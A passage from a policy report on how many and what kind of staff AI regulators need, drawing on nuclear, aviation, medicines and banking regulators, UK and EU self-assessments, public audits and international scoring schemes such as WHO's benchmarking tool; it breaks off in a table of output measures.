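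An equal fee for every developer would burden small companies more. Davies and Smakman warn that the cost of entering a regulated market can help large firms dominate it, as has happened in medicines. The NRC charges companies that apply to build advanced reactors $154 an hour instead of $337, because Congress told it to leave most overheads out of their bills. With such a discount, fee income per applicant would understate the work each application takes.

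### Why the ratios differ

A regulator needs some staff no matter how much it oversees. The NRC's budget for operating reactors includes 226 FTE for research, rulemaking, training and emergency response. If all 226 are fixed, the other 1,154 FTE come to about 12 per reactor. A regulator with 30 reactors would then need about 590 people, rather than the 436 implied by the simple ratio of staff to reactors, and one with five reactors would need about 290 rather than 73. The fixed part is surely smaller than 226 for a country with five reactors, since it needs less training and research than the US, but the simple ratio will usually be too low for a small industry.

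British nuclear regulation seems to support this. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had 671 full-time-equivalent staff in 2022, when Britain had about nine operating power reactors. That is about 75 per reactor, compared with 29 at the NRC when all its staff are counted. But part of the difference arises because the British office also oversees the construction of new reactors and Sellafield, a very large nuclear waste site.

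The number of staff a regulator needs also depends on how similar the things it regulates are. Inspectors can use much the same procedures at dozens of reactors, while the largest banks are each complicated in different ways. AI models are somewhere in between. Models from one developer often share training methods and safeguards, so later ones probably take less work to examine than the first. A regulator could therefore need many staff for its first five developers but relatively few more when those developers release more models.

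Mature standards reduce the work further. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core, and drug reviewers can check whether patients in a trial lived longer. Regulators publish guidance on which results a trial should measure, so companies know what evidence to submit. Davies and Smakman argue that regulators or other independent bodies should set these measures, because companies could otherwise game them. AI has few such agreed measures. In the Institute for Progress's estimate for CAISI, almost half of the staff in the main workstreams would develop evaluations and standards.

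A regulator with a long record can also see where it can safely do less, which is how the NRC justified cutting its inspection hours. An AI regulator that adopted the NRC's present ratio would be copying cuts based on 25 years of inspection results, without having such results of its own. The staffing of a nuclear regulator in its early years might be a better guide.

The aviation ratio is low because Boeing's employees do most of the checking. Drug companies also pay for and run their own clinical trials, but FDA staff review the results and decide whether to approve the drug. Frontier developers already test their own models, so a regulator that reads their results needs far fewer people than one that repeats the tests. But reading the results is enough only if the developers test honestly and well. To check this, the regulator has to repeat at least some of the tests, and it needs people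 skilled enough to do so.

The timing of oversight also affects staffing. A regulator's workload rises with the number of new products if it approves them before sale, but depends more on the number and complexity of firms if it supervises them continuously. The NRC does both, with 325 FTE for licensing operating reactors and 485 for overseeing them.

A regulator that concentrates its staff on approval may miss what happens later. Davies and Smakman cite a study of cancer medicines approved in Europe, which found that companies failed to complete 47 percent of the required follow-up work on time. They also cite an estimate that about 90 percent of harmful drug reactions in Britain go unreported. Monitoring after approval may matter more for AI, because a system's behaviour can change with new data or in a new setting. A regulator that acts only at the point of sale would also miss developers'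 internal use of their most advanced models before release.

### AI Now's doubts about the FDA model

The AI Now Institute notes that nobody has settled what would need an application in AI, which makes it hard to count anything per application. The FDA's authority begins when a company wants to market a drug. The institute points out that Walmart would count as an AI company if a regulator covered every company that develops an AI system for its own use. Other companies buy a model and adjust it, and it is unclear whether each adjusted version would be a new product. At the higher FDA ratio, 3,000 applications a year instead of ten would imply about 200,000 staff.

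Counting only models above a computing threshold would keep the number small but could leave out too much. The institute discusses a US threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for training a model. This was just above the amount used for the largest model in use at the time, so applying an FDA ratio to models above the threshold would have implied no staff. The institute also objects that the danger from an AI system depends on where people use it as well as on its size. Developers have since trained larger models, so the same threshold would now produce a different staffing estimate, even if the regulator's methods had not changed.

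The FDA can also keep a drug off the market if its staff are not satisfied, which gives the company a strong reason to answer their questions. Few AI testers have this power. The AI Now Institute considers this control over market entry critical to the FDA's effectiveness and finds no equivalent for AI as a whole. With 67 people for every new model, CAISI still could not delay a release, and even the AI Office does not approve models before sale.

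Copying the FDA could also mean copying its ties to industry. Regulators need people who understand the products, and many of those people have worked for the companies or hope to do so later. The institute gives the example of Scott Gottlieb, who joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. Strict rules against such moves can make it harder to hire good people, especially in a fast-moving technical field. A proposal for an industry-funded AI body would have to address both these ties and the influence that comes from fees.

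AI adds a conflict of interest that drug regulation doesn't have. Testing a model takes computing power, and the main American cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell AI products that the regulator would oversee. The regulator could therefore depend on these companies for the computing power to test their models, even if it took no fees.

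## Regulators' assessments of their own readiness

Asking AI regulators whether they can do their work is more direct than using the ratios from nuclear power, aviation, medicines or finance, none of which uses information from AI regulators themselves. Regulators know their own staff and caseload better than outsiders do, and asking them takes little effort, but they also stand to gain or lose from the answer.

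Self-assessment takes four main forms.

| Form | Who asks | Who answers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires and interviews | Researchers, sometimes on a ministry's behalf | Regulators' staff | Recommendations to government |
| Published strategies | Ministers | Regulators | Publication, and possibly changes in policy |
| Evidence to parliament | Members of parliament | Ministers or regulators' officials | A public record, and sometimes a committee report |
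| Reports required by statute | The European Commission, under the AI Act | National governments | Discussion by the AI Board, which may make recommendations |

Britain has used the first three since 2022, and the EU AI Act requires the fourth.

### The Turing study of 2022

The starting point in Britain is the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 study commissioned by the government's Office for AI. A working group of regulators helped shape this study of their own readiness by giving feedback at every stage.

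The researchers wanted to build a survey to track the AI readiness of every British regulator, but found that no single list of regulators existed. They compiled their own, which ran from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarised the study. The researchers then piloted the survey and interviewed staff at small, medium and large regulators.

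The interviewees described gaps in the regulatory system as a whole, in the skills of individual staff and, most prominently, in their organisations. Many regulators lacked a base of knowledge about AI and a way to spread new knowledge among their staff, and interviewees mostly attributed this to weak senior leadership. They also mentioned limited resources and poor coordination between regulators.

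Regulators of every size described similar obstacles, so the study is good evidence that the problem was widespread. It is much weaker evidence of how large the gap was, because "significant readiness gaps" can't be converted into a number of engineers. The interviews also took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they provide little evidence about readiness for today's general-purpose models.

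Gilbert + Tobin report that the regulators unanimously opposed a single AI regulator for the whole economy, and that they preferred a shared source of expertise at an independent research organisation. The Turing Institute recommended a hub at a politically independent centre of excellence in AI, a description that fits the institute itself. The hub may have been a good idea, but both the regulators and the institute, which wrote up their answers, could have benefited from it.

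### Asking Parliament's questions

In March 2023 the government published a white paper that left AI regulation to existing regulators. Parliamentarians then asked several departments how much of its budget each regulator spent on AI, and how many staff worked on it wholly or partly.

DSIT, the science and technology department, gave no figures for the four regulators covered by its answer, which the website Parallel Parliament republished. The four included Ofcom, which regulates communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The department said their AI work was hard to separate from their wider work. The Ministry of Defence's safety regulator had no dedicated AI posts, according to Parallel Parliament, although some staff were doing preparatory work as part of other jobs.

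DSIT's difficulty was real, because the number of AI staff depends on how much of their time people spend on AI. A regulator with ten people who work only on AI and 40 who sometimes do has 14 full-time equivalent (FTE) staff on AI if those 40 spend a tenth of their time on it, and 30 if they spend half. Most regulators probably don't record hours in enough detail to know the right figure. They could get a rough estimate with little effort by asking staff to log their time for two typical weeks.

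### The 2024 strategies and the £10 million fund

Ministers asked for much the same numbers a year later. *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State* (Donelan and Badenoch, 2024) asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to publish its approach to AI by 30 April 2024, and other regulators received similar requests. An annex suggested that each regulator compare its current capability with what it needed and, if possible, give the number of people working partly or fully on AI, the budget for that work and the skills required.

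This question was better than the parliamentary one because it asked about both sides of the gap. But regulators could decide the form and content of their replies, and each set its own standard for what it needed. Two regulators with identical staff could therefore report different gaps, or one could give numbers while the other described its plans in general terms. Adding people who work partly on AI to those who work entirely on it would also bring back the problem DSIT had described.

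Thirteen regulators replied with updates. In *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024), the UK government promised to review them as part of its wider work on regulation. Tarran (2024) reported in *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* that the government had announced £10 million to "jumpstart" regulators' AI capabilities in February. The updates were not due until almost three months later, so the regulators' published estimates of their needs can't have determined the amount.

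The House of Commons science committee called the fund "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge" that May, according to Wired-Gov. The law firm Wiggin reports the committee's calculation that if 14 regulators shared the fund equally, each would get about 0.0085 percent of Microsoft's annual turnover in the UK. Like other budget ratios, this comparison is imprecise, because Microsoft's turnover includes a great deal of office software. Each regulator's share, about £714,000, is more informative. It would pay for fewer than five people for a year at a full cost of £150,000 each. The committee suggested that the next government consider a levy on industry.

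The government was still designing a way to allocate the fund when a member asked how much had been paid out, according to Parallel Parliament. The government expected to launch the fund in summer 2024 and allocate the money by the end of 2025/26, but the July election brought in a new government. In September 2025, the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* announced £2.7 million for regulators' AI capability, to streamline regulation and help products reach the market faster. It is unclear whether this was part of the original £10 million.

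At about the same time, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four regulators work together, received £800,000 from the government's AI Capability Fund. It planned to spend the money on a digital library to help innovators find the rules that apply to them (DRCF, 2025). The library may save companies time, but it does little to address the shortage of AI knowledge inside regulators that the Turing study found.

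The government's questions changed as well. In January 2026, Kendall and Kyle asked regulators, in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), for plans by May and for annual reports on how their approach had enabled innovation and growth. The template for their letter contains no question about staff, budgets or gaps in capability, so there is no second set of answers with which to compare regulators' readiness in 2024 and 2026.

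The list of regulators is different too. The UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) lists nineteen recipients of the new letter. Ofcom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) are not among them, though all three published updates in 2024.

### What regulators told the human rights committee

A week after the new letter, Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), shows that the three regulators gave quite different answers when asked whether they needed more resources, expertise or powers.

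Andrew Breeze of Ofcom thought the pace of change was the biggest challenge, but that Ofcom was "resourced to meet" it. Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning, though Breeze did not say whether the 60 were among the 100. Ofcom estimates that about 150,000 online services fall under the Online Safety Act, or 2,500 for each AI expert. Most of those services will never need an AI expert's attention, but with so many services per expert, a staff count alone can't support the claim that Ofcom has enough staff.

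William Malcolm of the ICO said the regulator could always do more with more money but worked "within the envelope" it had. This is hard to use as evidence of the ICO's readiness, because almost any public body could say the same.

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, was much more direct. She said the commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its legal duties, and that the commission had taken on new duties since. She described this as a 35 percent cut over ten years, presumably after inflation. The government had promised to discuss future capacity with regulators before its spending review, but she said this "did not happen for us". Only weeks earlier, in a written answer, the AI minister had repeated a commitment to build regulators' capability (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

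The EHRC had the most to gain from complaining because it depends on a government grant, while Ofcom and the ICO get most of their money from fees. Its evidence is still fairly strong because anyone can check a frozen budget against published accounts. However, the budget doesn't show how much the commission spends on AI or how much it would need.

Press coverage blurred these differences. Computer Weekly's headline, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), fits Stephenson's evidence, but Breeze had told the same committee that Ofcom had the resources it needed. A reader who saw only the headline would probably assume all three regulators had asked for money.

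### Reporting under Article 70

Article 70(6) of the EU AI Act requires member states to report to the European Commission every two years on the money and staff of their national authorities, "with an assessment of their adequacy". The first reports were due on 2 August 2025. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where the member states discuss them and may make recommendations. Article 70(6) doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, and none appears to be public.

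The Commission asked member states for very little detail about their authorities' resources. Its director-general for digital policy, Roberto Viola, wrote to them 38 days before the deadline. The annex to his letter, the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, contains detailed questions about the legal basis of each authority. There is also a question about how the authorities that approve outside checkers of high-risk systems make sure they have enough competent staff. But the annex has only one sentence on the resources of national authorities in general, and it more or less repeats the Act. The annex includes no form to fill in and no definition of technical staff, so one government could send a table of full-time-equivalent staff by skill while another sends a paragraph saying that its resources are adequate.

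Many governments had no complete set of authorities to report on. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. According to *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026), nine of the 27 had officially designated their authorities in early 2026 and ten more were in the process of doing so. The number of states that had chosen their authorities was therefore nine, or 19 if draft laws and announcements are included. Marcelin's count of eight measured something slightly different, the number of single points of contact.

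Article 70 also gives governments a reason to report optimistically. The Act requires them to give their authorities adequate resources, so a government that reports a shortage admits breaking the law. The authority might prefer to report a shortage, but the member state has the duty to report.

The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the first of the postponed high-risk requirements begins to apply. They will be the Commission's last chance to learn about shortages before that happens, so it would make sense to ask for more than a one-sentence assessment.

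### How Poland reasoned about scarce specialists

Poland's government assessed its needs before it had an AI regulator. According to Króliński, its impact assessment for the law implementing the AI Act started from the scarcity of AI specialists. Requiring every existing regulator to build its own AI team would waste money and leave the regulators competing for the same few people. The government therefore proposed one new authority, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, to supervise the whole market. Most member states are instead dividing this work among existing regulators, and France plans to involve 14 bodies.

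To illustrate the first argument with an invented example, suppose 14 regulators each have enough AI work for one and a half specialists. A single authority could do all of it with 21. But a separate team of one or two people stops working when someone is ill or leaves, so each regulator would probably want at least three, or 42 in total. If only 30 specialists in the country are willing to work for the government, that is enough to staff the central authority but not the separate teams.

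However, the central authority has to learn about every sector, from health care to policing. If this made each case take 30 percent longer, it would need 27 specialists instead of 21, still far fewer than 42. But an AI specialist who doesn't understand hospitals may also make worse decisions, which this estimate doesn't include. Poland tried to reduce this problem by giving the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators seats on the new commission. It also planned a council of 9 to 15 outside experts, but their positions are unpaid and their opinions are not binding.

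The finance ministry then objected to the cost. Earlier drafts gave the commission its own bureau, but the February 2026 draft put the staff who do its daily work inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The commission would therefore depend on that ministry for its staff and budget, though it is supposed to oversee the ministry's policies independently.

Poland's reasoning is easier to check than a regulator's statement that it is ready. A critic can look up how many AI specialists the country has and what they earn, or dispute the claim that regulators would compete for them. The finance ministry also had strong reason to look for exaggeration, but its objections concerned money and did not establish how many specialists the new commission would need.

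### Why regulators may misjudge themselves

A regulator may overstate its readiness in order to protect its remit. The human rights committee was openly interested in a single AI regulator, which could take work away from existing ones. When a member asked about the idea, Breeze replied that Ofcom had "a good grasp" of what was happening in its sectors. That may well be true, but Ofcom would probably have said the same thing even if it were not.

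A regulator may also understate its readiness in order to win funding. Asked the same question, Stephenson said the government should first make sure that existing regulators had enough money. The two biases don't reliably cancel out, because their strength depends on the regulator's situation. A regulator will tend to sound confident when it faces a merger and short of staff when it is preparing for a spending review, and it could give both answers to different people in the same year.

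Ignorance is a harder problem than self-interest, since even an honest regulator may not know what it lacks. For example, a regulator might need 12 technical skills and have four of them, while its managers know of only six that it needs. It would report a gap of two when the real gap is eight. If it then hired an engineer who had one of the missing skills and pointed out five more that nobody had thought of, it would have five skills and know of 11 that it needs. Its reported gap would rise to six, although the real gap had fallen to seven.

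The regulator's reported gap has tripled because its capacity improved. A legislator comparing the reports from year to year would conclude that the new engineer had made matters worse. For the same reason, a regulator that reports no gap could be very well prepared or not prepared at all. The Turing study found that many regulators lacked basic knowledge of AI, which suggests that some of them also underestimated what they were missing.

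### Questions that give better answers

A list of required capabilities written by someone else helps regulators that don't know what they need. A successor to the Turing study, *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool*, sets out the capabilities a regulator needs at each stage of its work. A regulator can rate itself overall, by stage or by individual activity. Rating by activity is probably the most useful, because a manager who would readily call the whole organisation "fairly ready" may hesitate to say that it can test a medical chatbot. The regulator is still assessing itself, though, and the list will need updating as AI changes.

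Regulators have less room for optimism when asked about past work than when asked what they could do. A committee could ask when a regulator last examined a hiring tool for bias, who did the work and what they found. The ICO could answer well because it has audited companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools. The companies accepted all of its recommendations, of which there were about 300, according to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*. A regulator that has never done such work can still say who would do it and how long it would take.

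Questioners can discourage regulators from exaggerating their funding needs by asking what the money would buy. When Stephenson said the EHRC could do more with extra funds, the human rights committee's chair asked for a written account of the additional work and its cost. Parliament can check such an answer later. It could also ask what the regulator would stop doing if its AI budget fell by a tenth, since a regulator that can't answer may not know what it spends now.

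Repeating the same questions helps to correct for a regulator's habitual optimism or pessimism. Australia's Department of Finance recommends that federal regulators assess themselves every two years, either as a whole or for one function, using its *Regulator Maturity Model and Self-Assessment tool*. The tool is not specific to AI, but a regulator can compare its results with earlier ones. A regulator that always rates itself one level too high will still measure the change between two assessments correctly. The comparison fails if the regulator learns more about its needs in between, as in the example of the new engineer, so both assessments have to use the same list of required skills.

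The answers also depend on who fills in the form. Senior managers may know the budget but not whether the testing software works, while engineers may know whether the software works but not the budget. If both groups answer separately, a large difference between their answers shows where to look more closely. EU governments could similarly attach each authority's own assessment to the report they send to the Commission.

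Regulators are probably more candid when their answers are confidential. Those in the Turing study regarded academic institutions as a "safe space" for open discussion, according to Gilbert + Tobin. But Parliament can't hold a regulator to an answer it never sees. As a compromise, researchers could publish the combined results while each regulator publishes its own staff numbers and completed work, which outside auditors can check.

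## Outside audits and scored reviews of regulators

A regulator's account of its own readiness is more credible if an outsider has checked it. Public auditors check individual regulators, usually on behalf of a legislature. International organisations also review regulators of medicines, aviation, nuclear power and finance against common standards.

### How an auditor examines capacity

An auditor first picks criteria, the standards the regulator ought to meet. These may come from a law, the regulator's own plans or general guidance on good management. The auditor then collects evidence from personnel records, budgets, case files and interviews, and compares it with the criteria. US government auditors also look for the cause and effect of any shortfall.

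Suppose an auditor uses legal duties as the criteria for judging the hypothetical regulator that has 40 technical staff but needs 55 to evaluate models, review safety reports and investigate incidents. The auditor finds from the files that it finished all four evaluations but read none of the 40 safety reports, one of which described a serious flaw. The cause might be low pay, slow hiring or a manager who never asked for more posts. The staff count would be the same in each case, but the remedy could differ, since a bigger budget might do little about slow hiring.

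Auditors already have some criteria for judging staffing. In July 2026, Britain's public auditor, the National Audit Office (NAO), published eight lessons on workforce planning, including identifying future skills needs and dealing with staff shortages early (*Effective government workforce planning is key*). An auditor could apply these lessons to UK AISI without knowing how to test a model. Such an audit would show whether the institute plans ahead, but not whether it plans for the right skills.

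Auditors keep working after they issue a report. The European Commission's *Annual report to the Discharge Authority on internal audits* (2026) summarises 29 audits of the Commission's own departments. In one, the auditors told the translation department to define how it procures outsourced work. The department drew up 12 actions and says it has carried out the six due by the end of March 2026. Auditors later check such claims, and at the end of 2025 five "very important" recommendations were long overdue. Some recommendations from an audit of how the Commission assesses its staffing needs also remained open. That audit matters to the EU AI Office because the office gets its posts through the Commission.

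### Few audits of AI oversight

Public auditors have written far more about governments' own use of AI than about their ability to oversee AI developers. These are separate skills, because a department can use chatbots well without having anyone who could test a frontier model.

The National Audit Office (NAO) has mostly examined government's own use of AI. For a 2024 audit, it surveyed government bodies and found that 70 percent were piloting or planning uses of AI (*Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*). *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) also concentrates on AI in public services.

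In the United States, GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 10 of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them. One requirement, to plan for AI regulatory authorities, concerned oversight, but an agency could meet it without hiring anyone. GAO also found that the government's personnel office had not created or updated an occupational category for AI work. Without one, nobody can count AI specialists reliably from federal personnel records.

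A May 2025 GAO report came closer to auditing oversight by examining how financial regulators supervise the use of AI by banks and credit unions. GAO found that the credit union regulator's guidance on managing AI model risks lacked detail, and that the regulator had no authority to examine credit unions' technology suppliers. These findings concern a regulator's tools and powers, but credit unions buy AI and seldom build it. Neither GAO nor the NAO appears to have published an audit in 2025 or 2026 of whether CAISI or UK AISI can test frontier models.

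The evidence is clearer for the EU. The European Court of Auditors' *2026+ Work Programme* lists 73 reports for 2026 and 2027, and only one is mainly about AI. That report, due in 2027, will examine whether EU spending on supercomputers, data centres and similar technology helps the European AI industry grow. The Court's *Indicative timetable of publication of reports from January 2026 to December 2026* (2026) lists no reports on enforcement of the AI Act. None of the titles of the Commission's 29 internal audits mention the AI Office or its parent department.

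This is partly because the AI Office's enforcement powers began only in August 2026. But auditors can review a regulator before its powers begin. In July 2023 the NAO reported on Ofcom's preparations for regulating online safety, three months before the bill became law. A similar audit of the AI Office would have been useful in 2025, when it had no head of safety and no lead scientific adviser.

The 2024 audit by Mihails Kozlovs, a senior EU auditor, left AI regulation out of its scope, so it offers no evidence about whether the EU's AI Office can oversee developers. In the European Court of Auditors' *ECA Journal* (2026), Kozlovs wrote that the office's design and place in the hierarchy raised doubts about its ability and powers. He was discussing whether the office could fix weaknesses in how the EU funds and uses AI research, and his remark was not an audit finding.

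The court does have a suitable template in its audit of whether the European Central Bank uses its bank supervision tools efficiently and consistently, which it planned to publish in the third quarter of 2026. Auditors could ask the same about the AI Office's use of information requests and model evaluations. They would find it harder to judge whether an evaluation was any good, and may have a technical capacity gap of their own. Jorg Petrovič, who is responsible for the court's AI strategy, told the journal that auditing AI systems themselves "could become really technical" and that the court's IT auditors need regular training.

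### Staff competence in four international schemes

The World Health Organization (WHO) reviews national regulators of medicines, vaccines and other medical products with its Global Benchmarking Tool. The tool divides regulation into nine functions, such as approving products and inspecting factories, and has 268 indicators and sub-indicators (*Benchmarking Drug Regulatory Systems for Capacity Building*). Each sub-indicator has a fact sheet listing the evidence to review (*Leveraging WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool to strengthen capacity in clinical trials oversight*). Staff should have the competencies their duties require, but WHO (2023) acknowledges in its manual that the tool does not generally define those competencies or assess them directly. Assessors mostly infer them from the regulator's work, though they can also accompany its inspectors to observe them.

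The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic control. Its auditors work through several hundred questions, grouped under eight "critical elements". The element on technical staff requires a country to set minimum qualifications for its inspectors and to train them when they start and periodically afterwards. The number of inspectors comes under a different element, on how the country organises its oversight, so a country can do well on qualifications while having far too few inspectors.

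The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews nuclear regulators when their governments invite it. It sends experienced regulators from other countries to assess the host regulator against the agency's safety standards. The standards require a regulator to have enough qualified and competent staff for the number and nature of the facilities it oversees. They give no figure per reactor, so the reviewers must use their judgement. Many are well placed to do this because they do similar jobs at home.

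The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank review financial supervisors. They assess bank supervisors against the 29 Basel Core Principles, which an international committee of bank supervisors wrote. The principles' criteria on resources are unusually specific. A supervisor needs a budget for enough skilled staff, pay that attracts and keeps them, and the means to hire outside experts. It must also regularly review the skills it has and those it will need. An assessor who applied these criteria to the AI Office would presumably question its low pay for senior technical roles.

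### How a regulator gets its score

In the medicines scheme, the regulator first scores itself and uploads its evidence. WHO checks both, then sends a team of its own staff and outside experts to formally assess the regulator. For each sub-indicator, the regulator gets 0 if it has done nothing, 0.25 if work is under way, 0.75 if it has finished too recently to have much of a record, and 1 if it has met the requirement consistently over time.

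Each sub-indicator belongs to one of four maturity levels. The regulator's level in each function depends on how many requirements it has fully met, not on an average of its scores.

| Maturity level | Meaning | Requirements fully met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No formal approach | No minimum |
| 2 | Reactive approach | 95% of those at levels 1 and 2 |
| 3 | Stable, well-functioning system | All at levels 1 and 2, and 90% at level 3 |
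| 4 | Emphasis on continual improvement | All at levels 1 to 3, and 80% at level 4 |

Work on the remaining requirements at those levels must at least have started. The country's overall level is that of its weakest function.

Under this rule, a regulator that meets more sub-indicators can get a lower level. The function that covers the regulatory system as a whole has 60 sub-indicators: 4 at level 1, 7 at level 2, 27 at level 3 and 22 at level 4. A regulator that fully meets 59 of them but has done nothing about one at level 1 or 2 gets level 1. A regulator that meets all 38 at the first three levels, and none at level 4, gets level 3.

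ICAO's method would put these two regulators in the opposite order. Its auditors mark each question satisfactory or not satisfactory and calculate a percentage:

effective implementation = 100 × (satisfactory answers / applicable questions)

By this formula the first regulator would get 98 percent and the second 63 percent. A percentage can show small improvements that would not change a maturity level. But it gives every question the same weight, so a country with good legislation can make up for a lack of trained inspectors in its score. ICAO separately declares a "significant safety concern" when a country's failings pose an immediate risk.

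IAEA reviewers make recommendations where a regulator falls short of the standards, make suggestions where it could do better, and record good practices, but they don't give a score. In Japan in 2016, they recommended that the nuclear regulator do more to attract competent and experienced staff. A legislator can act on that more easily than on a score of 63 percent. But it would be a mistake to compare countries by counting recommendations, because reviewers tend to make more of them when they look at more facilities and activities.

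The IMF and World Bank give one of four grades, from compliant to noncompliant, for each banking principle and do not combine the grades into a total, so a strength in one area usually doesn't hide a weakness in another. However, one principle covers the supervisor's resources, independence and legal protection together. A poor grade on it could mean that the supervisor has too few examiners or that ministers interfere with its decisions, and only the assessors' comments show which.

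### Who sees the results and what a low score costs

WHO publishes the names of regulators that reach level 3 or 4, under an agreement it makes with them before the assessment. Its *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs)* (2026) is dated 24 August. WHO shares detailed results with donors or other countries only if the regulator consents. In informal exercises, WHO staff may withhold the overall level from the regulator to avoid discouraging it. A regulator that disputes a formal result can appeal, and WHO should reply within 60 days.

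As a result, the public can see good scores but not bad ones. Fewer than 30 percent of countries have a confirmed level of 3 or better, according to *Perspectives on systematic capacity building in pharmaceutical regulation*. A country missing from the list may have scored badly or never had a formal assessment.

ICAO publishes countries' percentage scores and any unresolved significant safety concerns. The IAEA usually publishes its reviews unless the government objects. The IMF and World Bank need the government's consent to publish theirs.

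A low score has the most serious consequences in aviation, because other countries can restrict airlines from the country that received it. After ICAO found serious failings in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the US government downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand therefore had a strong commercial reason to hire and train inspectors, and ICAO lifted its concern in 2017.

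In medicines, a poor review mainly hurts exporters, because a vaccine maker generally can't get WHO's approval for sales to UN agencies unless its national regulator has reached level 3. In nuclear power and banking, a critical review carries no automatic penalty, but it may embarrass governments, and the IMF can make reforms a condition of a loan.

A bad score would currently have few consequences for an AI oversight body. Developers sell their models abroad whether or not their home government can test them, and some might prefer a weak regulator. Governments could change this by refusing to rely on test results from any body that scores below a certain level. The score would have to be public to have much effect on legislators. The details might have to stay confidential, because a list of the tests a regulator can't run would be useful to a developer with something to hide.

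### Adapting the medicines tool

The medicines tool is reasonable to adapt because it covers a regulator's whole job and requires specific evidence. *Development of a self-assessment/benchmarking tool for regulators of veterinary medicines* provides a precedent, having compared four existing schemes, including WHO's. However, veterinary medicines are much closer to human medicines than AI models are.

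For each regulatory function, the tool has much the same four requirements on staff. The table applies them to model evaluation.

| Requirement in the medicines tool | Question for an AI oversight body | Evidence to review |
|---|---|---|
| Enough competent staff, judged by education, training, skills and experience | For each risk it must assess, does the body have enough people who can design, run and interpret the tests? | List of required tests, hours each takes, names and past work of the people assigned |
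| Up-to-date job descriptions | Does each evaluator's job description state which tests they run, who approves the findings and who may handle a model's weights? | Job descriptions, organisation chart, access records |
| A training plan, updated at least once a year | Does the plan cover the newest kinds of model and the tools for testing them? | Current plan, date of last change, training budget |
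| Training records and checks that the training worked | Can evaluators do something after training that they couldn't do before? | Attendance records, results of practical exercises |

An assessor could apply the second and third requirements to AI almost unchanged. Someone with no knowledge of AI can check whether an evaluator has a job description and whether it matches their work. Updating the training plan yearly is probably too slow, since developers release new models every few months, but an AI version of the requirement could set a shorter interval.

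The fourth requirement carries over only in part. An assessor can check training attendance records the same way in any field. To check that the training worked, the assessor could give evaluators a model with a known hidden flaw and see whether they find it, but nobody has agreed how hard the flaw should be to find or how many evaluators should succeed.

The first requirement matters most and is the hardest to apply. Most of the AI Office's safety staff apparently have technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, but this doesn't show that anyone there can test whether a model could help with biological weapons. The assessor would also need to know how many people such a test takes.

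Two competent assessors could therefore give the same regulator different levels. Suppose the hypothetical regulator meets every requirement at levels 1 and 2 for model evaluation, and the four staff requirements are the only ones at level 3. Its job descriptions and training plan get full marks, but its training records get 0.25 because it has never checked whether the training worked. The first assessor sees that four evaluations need 40 people, counts 40 technical staff and gives the regulator a score of 1 for competent staff. The second assessor thinks a test for biological risk needs at least two virologists, finds none and gives it 0.25.

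The first assessor's scores average 81 percent and the second's 63 percent. WHO rounds 10 percent of four requirements up to one, so a regulator can reach level 3 with one requirement unfinished. The regulator therefore gets level 3 from the first assessor and level 2 from the second. Both assessors saw the same staff and files, and disagreed only about what counts as a competent team.

Medicines assessors have more help with that question. WHO has a separate competency framework for regulators' staff, and the tool has to follow WHO's guidelines on the quality, safety and efficacy of medical products. AI has few agreed equivalents. Until the main tests have agreed methods, an assessor could at least ask the oversight body to state in advance which skills each test requires, then check whether it has people with those skills. This would show where staff are missing, but not whether the tests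 were poorly chosen.

The tool's independence requirements are easier to apply to AI. For example, when a regulator decides that quality tests are necessary, a manufacturer's laboratory must not carry them out on the regulator's behalf. An AI version could similarly bar a regulator from counting a developer's test results as its own. It would also need a rule on when a regulator may run tests on a developer's computers.

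WHO also accepts that regulators rely on one another's assessments, as long as each remains responsible for its own decisions. This approach would suit AI, because a small country could use UK AISI's results and employ only enough specialists to judge them. An assessor would then need to check whether those specialists could recognise a weak evaluation.

Setting the overall level by the weakest function would work badly for bodies that can't compel developers. UK AISI would presumably fail any basic requirement for legal powers, so its overall level would be 1 however good its evaluators were. WHO lets a regulator leave out a requirement that doesn't apply, but only if it can explain why the omission does no harm. That would be hard to argue for a lack of power over developers. Rating legal powers and technical staff separately would avoid this problem.

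Finding assessors could be difficult too. WHO draws them from a roster of qualified experts, mostly from other countries' regulators, and excludes anyone who has given technical support to the regulator under review. In AI, many of the people qualified to assess a testing body work for UK AISI, for other testing bodies that cooperate with it, or for developers. Lending ten evaluators for a two-week review would occupy about a tenth of UK AISI's technical staff.

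## Judging capacity by what evaluators produce

Even an outsider without a team of qualified assessors can learn something about an oversight body from its finished work. A testing body that regularly finds serious flaws that developers missed must have some competent people, whatever their job titles or degrees. But output also depends on which models developers share and what governments let the testing body publish.

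### Six measures of output

| Measure | How to calculate it | What affects it besides skill |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of frontier models that the body tested | Whether developers give access |
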